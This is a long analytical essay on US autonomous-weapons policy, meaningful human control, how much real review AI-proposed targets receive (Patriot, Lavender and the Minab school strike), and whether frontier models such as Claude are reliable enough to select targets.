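Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, holds the research post. Before the weapon enters service, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces Michael.

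At the first review, the officials check that the weapon's design and plans allow for human judgement, that its method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to other people and objects, and that lawyers have made a preliminary review. At the second, they look for results, including tests under realistic conditions, a demonstration that the controls and training work, and a completed legal review. The process starts again if a later version's algorithms, targets or operating environment differ so substantially that the earlier approval doesn't cover it.

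Four kinds of weapon escape the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions apply only when the weapon's targets are objects, so a sentry gun that selected and fired on intruders on foot would need senior approval even with a guard watching it. An exempt weapon must still meet the requirements for design, testing and training, and the programme must record why the weapon qualifies for the exemption.

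In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of one of the reviewers. Human Rights Watch calls this a loophole. The testing duties and the law of armed conflict still apply under a waiver, but the reviewers no longer check compliance before the weapon reaches the troops. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver it grants.

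Outsiders have little evidence of how strict the review is. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the Directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to go through the review, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States may have developed nothing that needed approval, or programmes may have kept their designs within the exemptions. Congress has since ordered annual reports, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

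There is also some reason to doubt that programmes follow the department's guidance closely. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, which found that AI projects, including weapons, do not always follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. The Directive relies on the department's wider AI principles, such as people being able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways, so loose compliance with them would weaken the Directive too.

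### A rule the Pentagon can rewrite

The Directive has never banned autonomous weapons. When the 2023 version came out, Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official working on the policy, saying it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The revision lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

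One deputy secretary of defense approved the 2012 version of the Directive, and another approved its replacement. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for the next version. This put the Directive, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* called "relatively obscure", at the centre of an argument in Washington. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the new version by early December. The memorandum also orders a review every year, and CSIS notes that the Directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle.

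The new version could be stricter or looser than the 2023 text. The White House wants it to be consistent with a policy that military AI must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Read strictly, that would rule out a drone that nobody can reach after launch, which the 2023 text allows, but on a looser reading it would be enough to correct the software before the next launch.

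Congress has required the Pentagon to report any change to the Directive within 30 days and explain it, but the Pentagon does not need Congress's consent to make one. A developer that relied on the Directive during the negotiations of early 2026 would therefore have relied on a text that its customer could rewrite, and that the president ordered rewritten a few months later. Even unchanged, the Directive would not have replaced Anthropic's contractual limit, because it regulates the weapons that Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of.

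### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, a few months after the first version of the Directive. The group asked the British government to require such control over individual attacks. It considered general supervision of an operation insufficient because an officer can oversee a campaign without knowing anything about a particular strike. In later papers, the group said that control would require predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, human judgement in time to affect the result, and someone accountable for that result.

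By this standard, a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals does not control the attack. The Directive classes some weapons as semi-autonomous because an operator formally selects each target, but these weapons would fail the standard if the operator did not really understand what was on the screen.

According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, 42 states backed meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. NATO's principles instead refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The British government combines the two standards in its policy, promising meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

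The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the phrase precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will and moral responsibility, which holds that people control their actions if those actions come from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory from a person's mind to a whole system of people and machines, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

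The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If children beside the truck are a reason for the commander to hold fire, a drone under meaningful control must hold fire when they are there. A drone that recognises launchers perfectly but does not account for children fails this condition.

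The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can both understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold that person responsible for the result. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives an example from an ordinary firefight. As a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the enemy. The platoon fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos at once told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. The tracing condition was met even though the decision was wrong, so meeting it does not guarantee a good outcome.

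Neither condition requires a person to act at the moment of the strike. A drone that no one is watching could satisfy both if it responded to the right reasons and its commander understood it. Requiring an operator's approval does not guarantee that either condition is met, since a tired operator might approve every suggestion. Someone other than the commander may also satisfy the tracing condition. If only an engineer at the developer understands how a model will behave, the engineer is a better candidate, though few engineers would know enough about the battlefield to foresee what the model will do there.

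### Whether the phrase is too vague to apply

Critics object that the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" sets no threshold. Two governments could sign the same promise while one approved every target by hand and the other only switched its weapons on. An officer deciding whether to release a drone could not work out from the phrase how much control was required. Many older weapons might also fail the test, since a bomber crew in 1943 often had little idea which buildings its bombs would hit.

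Defenders reply that the law of war already relies on terms that are open to interpretation. Commanders use manuals, training and past cases to decide what harm is "excessive" and which precautions are "feasible". Vagueness is also a poor reason to prefer the Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is no more precise. Arms Control Today observes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, which a Senate committee's bill tries to supply. The bigger difference is that "appropriate" allows a particular strike to involve no human judgment if circumstances call for it, whereas "meaningful" sets a minimum, though it leaves that minimum undefined.

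The reply is less convincing for contracts and engineering. Lawyers have had decades to work out what "excessive" means, but they have hardly any comparable practice with "meaningful control", and programmers cannot implement that term without a more specific definition. A developer that wanted to put the standard into a contract would have to turn it into checkable conditions, such as how long a weapon may search, over what area, and whether an operator can recall it.

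### Whether the law already requires a human decision

The First Additional Protocol addresses its main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Lawyers who believe that the law already requires a human decision start from these words. They argue that a person must verify the target and weigh the likely harm to civilians, because a drone cannot owe a duty or be punished by a court for breaking one. The person must do this close enough to the time of the strike that the facts still hold. On this view, an officer who releases a weapon without knowing what it will hit has not made the required judgement.

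The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* states that the rules on attacks place obligations on persons, not weapons, so a weapon need not make legal judgements as long as its user complies. A commander can comply when activating the system by considering what it will look for, how well it recognises its targets and who is likely to be nearby. A submarine captain who launches a cruise missile makes a similar judgement, without being able to see who will walk past the target an hour later. The legality of the captain's decision depends on the information available at launch.

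That comparison is limited because the captain chose a particular building, and analysts could check what it was. An officer who sends drones after any launcher in a district has no particular object to check and can only check the drones. If they examine 300 ordinary lorries and mistake one in a hundred for a launcher, the officer should expect about three attacks on lorries but cannot know which ones, or who will be in them. Lawyers disagree over whether knowing an error rate counts as verifying a target, and the diplomats who agreed the Protocol in 1977 did not settle the question.

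The Protocol does require commanders to do everything "feasible" to verify a target, which settles some cases. If an operator could look at each lorry over a video link without letting the launcher escape, the commander probably has to arrange this check. If jamming makes it impossible, the law does not require it, but the commander must still judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

It is less clear whether the duty to cancel an attack requires human judgement. The duty arises once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, and the clause does not specify to whom. Software that broke off an attack on recognising an ambulance might satisfy it. But if nobody is watching and the software cannot recognise its own mistake, the error never becomes apparent to anyone, and the commander avoids the duty by having set up the attack that way. A court would probably treat that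 as a failure to take precautions.

Some campaigners, including Human Rights Watch, also invoke the Martens clause, which appears in the Protocol and older treaties. Where no specific rule applies, the clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The campaigners argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates both. The clause is a weak basis for a ban because governments disagree about what it adds to the written rules and because public conscience is hard to establish.

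On the better reading, existing law limits how much a commander can decide in advance but contains no general rule that a person must approve every target. The longer the weapon searches and the wider the area it covers, the less the commander's knowledge at activation helps predict what it will hit.

### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol, after which the campaign group is named, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would forbid using it in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the Protocol but has long reviewed weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the Pentagon intends to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

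Reviewers can reject a weapon that nobody could aim at a military target. They can also approve a weapon with conditions, such as allowing its use at sea but not in towns. They cannot settle whether a future attack will be proportionate, because that depends on who is there at the time. Each state reviews its own weapons, no outside body checks the result, and the Protocol does not require states to publish it.

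Weapons reviews are also hard to apply to software. The Directive calls for review of a "modification" but doesn't specify how large a code change must be to count. A general-purpose model such as Claude is not a weapon when the developer supplies it, so any review is due only when an armed force builds it into one, and the developer may never see the findings. Targeting software that only displays its output to a staff officer may not get a weapons review under the Directive, though the Protocol's wider phrase "means or method of warfare" could cover it.

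### A swarm released for two hours

Suppose a commander sends 40 armed drones over an area ten kilometres square for two hours to destroy one model of mobile missile launcher. The drones share sensor data, divide the targets among themselves and attack. Any that find no launchers return to base.

Under Directive 3000.09, the swarm is autonomous because its targets are defined as a class, one model of launcher, and nobody selects the individual vehicles. No exemption applies because it is attacking rather than defending, so it needs both senior approvals or a waiver. The area limit and the two-hour limit would help it pass review, provided that the drones stop when they reach either limit. Testers would have to test the drones against decoys and jamming, and the operators would need training. But if the reviewers were satisfied, the commander could release the swarm without anyone having to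 watch it or approve a strike.

Commanders must use a weapon in keeping with its design, testing and approval, so an officer could not release a swarm over a city if reviewers had approved it only for open desert. Ramos would draw a similar line, accepting that such weapons may work on the open ocean or at high altitude but not in close ground combat, where someone at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to fire.

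Whether the swarm is under meaningful human control depends largely on what counts as an "individual attack". If each drone's dive is a separate attack, the swarm fails Article 36's original demand, because no person exercises judgement over any single dive. If the whole release is one attack, the commander might meet the demand by knowing the area well enough. That knowledge would probably stay accurate for two hours in empty desert with recent surveillance and no road nearby, but in a town it could be out of date within minutes.

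Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions lead to a similar split. In the desert, a drone that recognises only launchers may track the commander's reasons, because hardly anything else there would be a reason to hold fire. In the town, it would also have to respond to a school bus pulling up beside the launcher, and to a launcher that is plainly wrecked and no longer worth the risk to the people in the flats. Tracing requires someone who understands how the 40 drones behave together, and a commander who has read only the manual for one drone may not understand that.

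A video link and a recall button would strengthen the case for the town, but only if the operator had time to use them. If each drone found a possible target every ten minutes, one operator would have to judge a new vehicle every 15 seconds.

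## What human approval amounts to in practice

Those 15 seconds come from a sum that works for any system in which people approve targets that a machine proposes:

minutes per target = reviewers × 60 ÷ targets per hour

With 20 operators instead of one, each operator would have five minutes per vehicle at the swarm's rate of 240 vehicles an hour. Only people on duty at the same time count as reviewers, so a staff of 60 working in three shifts counts as 20.

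Dividing reviewers' working hours by the number of targets gives a best case for the time each target gets, because reviewers also eat, confer and wait for pictures to load, and targets tend to arrive in bursts. If two people must check each target separately and the number of reviewers stays the same, each has half as long. An armed force can also add analysts much more easily than generals. If one general must approve every strike and 20 files arrive each hour, the general has three minutes per file, however many people prepared it. Three minutes may be enough to approve a file that a good team spent a week on, but it is rarely enough to find something the team missed.

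Targeting software can find more targets and let an armed force manage with fewer people. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe how 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The software does much of the work that the others used to do, so the remaining 20 are not necessarily short of time. But fewer people handle each file, so there are fewer who might spot a mistake in it.

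### What reviewers can see, and what it costs them to refuse

A reviewer with an hour to spend can still approve a bad target if nothing on the screen suggests it is bad. Suppose the software shows an officer a truck beside a block of flats, labelled "probable launcher" with a score of 92%. The officer can examine the picture, but not the thousands of images the software passed over or the intercepted call that an analyst discounted. The score might mean that 92 out of 100 such labels proved correct in tests, or only that the truck's outline closely matches a launcher's. If a language model also wrote the intelligence summary, the officer is checking the model's conclusion against its own account of the evidence.

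The officer must also be able to refuse without great effort or serious consequences. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a written explanation to a superior, a tired officer will tend to approve. Wrongly refusing is also much riskier for the officer than wrongly approving. A launcher that the officer spares may kill soldiers that evening, and everyone will know who spared it, whereas if the officer approves a strike on a lorry by mistake, the error may never be discovered. Where the crew can only veto an attack, as with a Patriot battery in automatic mode, the attack goes ahead if they hesitate.

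A person's doubts about a target cannot prevent a mistaken strike if that person has no way to stop it. In May 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it, and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the target and telephoned colleagues in Europe about it, but the attack went ahead.

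### Automation bias in experiments

Even with time, evidence and the power to refuse, people may accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Psychologists call this automation bias. It includes acting on a wrong recommendation and failing to act because the machine gave no warning. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

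*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment in a military setting on both distrust of AI and over-reliance on it. In 2022 they tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew more.

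In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

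The cadets also changed their answers more often after hearing that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of cases) than after hearing that testing was still under way (4.6%). Encouragingly, this suggests that officers can adjust their trust if they get honest information about a system.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates aversion. The number of trials counted is close to the total number of easy rounds with an AI adviser, so the figure seems to include people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with them.

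The experiment was a mild test because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting screen normally shows the machine's proposal first. The advice was also wrong half the time, which gave participants much more reason to stay alert than a system that is nearly always right would. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a model can therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

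Professionals can do much worse than the cadets did, even in their ordinary work and away from combat. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

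### The Patriot crews of 2003

A fatal accident during the invasion of Iraq shows the same problem in combat. On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet's automatic identification signal was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. Britain's Ministry of Defence concluded in 2004 that the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited.

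On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had given an order to fire.

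In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That training made sense against the mass missile attacks Patriot was designed to counter. But Iraq fired few missiles, while the United States and its allies flew tens of thousands of sorties. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a low rate of classification errors could produce more false alarms than real ones. Both crews had the power to prevent the launch, as policy requires for supervised weapons, but one had a minute to question the system's classification and the other did not realise what its order would do.

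### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known claim about nominal approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000.

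The officers said the army had checked a sample of a few hundred names, found about 90% of them correct, and then allowed staff to rely on the list. One said he handled dozens of targets a day and spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. He called himself "a stamp of approval". Sixty targets in an eight-hour shift would leave eight minutes for each, so the pace alone does not explain the 20 seconds. He may have seen nothing on the screen worth checking, or the army may have told him no more was necessary. The officers also described superiors shouting at them for more targets.

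The army denied the central claims. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

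Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the officers are anonymous and the army has not released its records. Both could be partly true, since staff may not have carefully followed the rule requiring an independent examination in the first weeks of the war. The 20-second check may also have been one of several. But if the reported numbers are right, the list contained about 3,700 people who did not belong on it, and confirming that a target was male would have removed very few of them.

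If a commander chose the level of confidence, that was one decision about a whole class of people. The officers who handled individual names added little to it, so the commander's choice does not make their approvals any more real.

### The pace of the war with Iran

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, US officials spoke openly about using AI to choose targets faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, said on 11 March that AI tools did in seconds what had taken hours or days. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he added, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He told a later Pentagon briefing that people were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

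The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describes how Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven also identified the unit best placed to attack each target and proposed munitions and directions of approach. Staff could therefore receive a nearly complete strike plan and had to decide whether anything was wrong with it.

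Cooper did not say how many people reviewed the targets, so the formula gives only a range. In his *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services* (2026), he reported over 13,500 strikes in the whole 38-day campaign. The Decoder reported that Maven, with Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The table also includes the 96-hour figure from Stanley's court filing and the total Cooper gave on 11 March.

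| Reported figure | Average per hour | Time for each with one reviewer on duty | Time for each with 20 on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours (Stanley) | 21 | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 5,500 targets in about 11 days (Cooper) | 21 | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 1,000 suggested targets on day one (The Decoder) | 42 | 1.4 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 13,500 strikes in 38 days (Cooper) | 15 | 4.1 minutes | 81 minutes |

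Aircraft may hit one target several times, so the number of strikes is not the number of targets. The calculation also leaves out work done before the war. An analyst who studied a missile factory in January did not need to start again in March. The Israeli army said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, but over thousands of targets that may come to only an hour or a few hours each.

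With 20 reviewers, the pace left reasonable time to review a fixed site that somebody had recently examined, so the figures do not show that Americans approved strikes without thinking. The same pace would have left far less time for a senior commander who had to approve everything personally. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that approval usually comes from a three-star commander, or someone higher for a sensitive target. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the newspaper that the campaign was so fast and large that older targets may not have been rechecked.

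### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Teachers had just begun sending the children home because of the war, and some parents were waiting outside. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths, has named at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same totals, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

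The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards navy base. Satellite images examined by the Washington Post show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and that it had its own entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that the school also had a website and had been online for years.

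The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next door, and Just Security notes that no other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. A preliminary US military inquiry reached the same conclusion in March, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). President Trump suggested, without evidence, that Iran might have fired the missile. In early July the Associated Press (2026) reported that his administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings. The findings had reached Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had still not published them on 23 October, ten days after Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth asking for a release date.

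Unnamed officials attribute the strike to old information. One person familiar with it told the Washington Post that the US target list identified the building as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot nearby. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with a number and an office responsible for updating its entry. According to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not exchange information.

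AI's role is much less certain. Maven and Claude were in use during the campaign, and Maven was suggesting targets. The Pentagon has published nothing to show whether Maven recommended the school, carried over an existing entry or had no part in the decision, or whether Claude processed information about the site. Critics blamed excessive reliance on AI. A former senior defence official warned the Washington Post against that conclusion, saying that US planners had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades and had probably listed the site long before. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

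*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) makes the most detailed case against blaming AI. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, said that analysts had missed the changes in the satellite pictures and had either overlooked or failed to record public information about the school. Reviewers would have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the attack, but unless they compared new pictures with old ones, they would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

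If that account is right, more time per target would not have saved the school, because the reviewers would have spent it looking at the same outdated file. Software could still have contributed, because a program that takes an old database entry, attaches exact coordinates and ranks it by importance can make the entry look recently checked. The inquiry will have to establish whether that happened at Minab.

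An honest mistake may still be unlawful, because commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Because the school had a website, it is difficult to argue that the US military could not have checked the target properly.

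### Mistakes that people make without AI

People misidentify targets even without AI. In August 2021, a US drone crew and analysts in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. A US Air Force investigation attributed the mistake to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new facts as support for what one already believes. The reviewers had plenty of time and live video, but nobody successfully challenged the original suspicion.

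Human operators sometimes overrule a machine that is correct. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. Human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, according to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times. They were more accurate than Maven was at the time, but still made an error in about one case in six.

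Software might also have caught the mistake at Minab. Albergotti points out that programs can compare satellite pictures pixel by pixel, and that an internet search would have turned up the school. The military already had image-comparison software, but usually ran it only after a reviewer had flagged something odd. It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison here. Running one on every old target before approval would have used AI to check the target list rather than add to it.

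Medicine offers better evidence than war that this division of labour can work. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, doctors used AI to sort breast X-rays by risk, sending the most suspicious to two radiologists and most of the others to one. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method detected 29% more cancers than ordinary double reading, with 44% less reading work and no significant rise in false alarms. A hospital can learn from later tests which readings were wrong, but an armed force may never learn who was in a building it destroyed, so it has much less chance to correct its software or staff.

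The case for machine help is therefore reasonable, but it depends on what commanders do with the time they save. They can examine each doubtful target for longer or attack more targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told Albergotti there would be a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

### When approval is real

An approval is real if the reviewer would probably have refused a bad target. This depends on speed and on the order in which information appears on the screen. A reviewer who studies the pictures and writes down what they show before seeing the software's label has an opinion to compare with it, as the cadets did. Kahn and colleagues cite research that the best protection against automation bias is to design systems so that people must verify the output independently. Simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust,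 so a language model's fluent paragraph about why the truck is a launcher may do more harm than good.

The file should show where each fact came from and when somebody last confirmed it. A reviewer who read "military building, last checked 2013" would be more likely to ask whether the building's use had changed than one who saw only a coordinate and a priority number. Reviewers also need to see any evidence that the target is not valid, including notes from analysts who disagree, and to know how often the software has been right in similar terrain and weather.

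Someone also has to protect the time reviewers have for each target. Headquarters can limit the number of new targets per reviewer, so that a surge lengthens the queue instead of leading to more attacks. If time runs out before a reviewer has decided on a target that poses no immediate danger, the strike should not go ahead. Any reviewer who doubts a target should be able to put it on hold without a superior's permission, and refusals should need no more paperwork than approvals. A contract clause that only required a person to approve each target would secure none of this, because an officer with 20 seconds to review each one would satisfy it.

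These conditions cannot all hold when a missile is a minute away, because a ship's crew under attack has no time to study a file. People make the real decision earlier, when they choose what the ship's gun may fire at, where, and for how long. Calling the crew's silence approval would only hide that earlier decision, which is the one to examine.

For planned strikes, an armed force can measure whether its reviewers are really deciding. A high approval rate proves little, because the targets could have been good or nobody could have been checking. Airport security services test their staff by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they examine. A headquarters could test its officers the same way in exercises by adding schools, clinics and crane lorries to the target list, then raising the pace until the officers stopped catching them.

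## Whether current AI models are reliable enough to choose targets

Anthropic's limit on weapons covered attacks in which no officer reviews the target, so nobody would catch the software's mistakes. Whether the company had good reason to refuse depends largely on how often the software would be wrong.

### What Amodei claimed and what supports it

Amodei wrote in February that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", while conceding that the country may one day need them. By frontier systems he meant the most capable general models, such as Claude. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, which he called vital to the defence of democracy. He also argued that, without proper oversight, nobody can rely on fully autonomous weapons to show the critical judgement that trained troops show every day. For example, a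 model could recognise every launcher correctly and still fire when a school bus pulls up.

The public record contains little direct evidence that current models are too unreliable to choose targets. Although Amodei had cited Claude's training and testing, Anthropic's complaint, as Alaska Native News quoted it, states that the company "has never tested Claude for those uses" and lacks confidence that Claude would work reliably or safely in lethal autonomous warfare. Both statements can be true if Amodei was reasoning from Claude's failures at other work. But that inference better supports saying that nobody has shown Claude can choose targets reliably than saying that it cannot. The weaker statement may be enough for a supplier deciding whether to sell a product for lethal use.

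Some of the background is undisputed. The August order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that language models can give answers that depart from their makers' goals or repeat mistaken judgements from their training data, and that these risks grow when a model acts with little or no supervision.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had signed, in a personal capacity, a court brief supporting Anthropic. According to Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government*, the brief states that the best available systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". The signatories know the technology and, as employees of Anthropic's competitors, had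 no commercial reason to help it, but they were giving an opinion rather than test results.

In the Pentagon's public reply, a post quoted in Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*, Parnell argued that no company should dictate how the department makes operational decisions. He did not address whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets.

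### Steering a drone to a target that someone has chosen

The most impressive results for AI in weapons come from a different kind of software. A drone's vision system is a neural network trained on labelled pictures. It scores how closely each part of an image matches the types of object it has learned, and treats any score above a set threshold as a detection. It cannot use an intercepted phone call as evidence or infer why a truck is parked where it is.

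Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) gives a Ukrainian ministry's account of how the drones' guidance works. In flight, the drone's computer compares roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite pictures to find its position when jamming blocks satellite navigation. Near the target, the software looks for military equipment in the live video and takes over the steering. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (2026) puts this final phase at the last several hundred metres. Because the software is steering, the drone can complete its attack after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, dates large-scale use of such guidance to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on longer-range ones.

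Autonomous navigation appears to make drones much more likely to hit their targets. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Kateryna Bondar's estimate that it raises the hit rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The gain would be closer to a doubling if manually flown drones hit their targets 30–50% of the time, as a Ukrainian official said in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones puts the success rate of one partly AI-operated model, the Hornet, above 80%, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. But one pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly on vehicles moving over rough ground.

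These figures measure whether the drone hit something, usually something a person had picked. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets by themselves. The same is true of some Russian drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites the developers of the Tyuvik, who describe it as striking autonomously after an operator has determined the target. If an operator mistook a crane lorry for a launcher and the drone flew straight into it, the strike would count as a hit, so a commander can't use the hit rate to work out how often drones hit the wrong thing.

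Some weaknesses of vision models would matter more in choosing targets than in the last few hundred metres. These models work best on scenes that resemble their training pictures. Snow, smoke, fresh camouflage or an unfamiliar make of lorry can all lower their accuracy, and they may still give a wrong answer a high confidence score. Ukrainian developers have retrained publicly available models on a lot of footage from their own front. An army sent to a new region would have no such footage at first, so its models' error rate could be much higher there than in tests.

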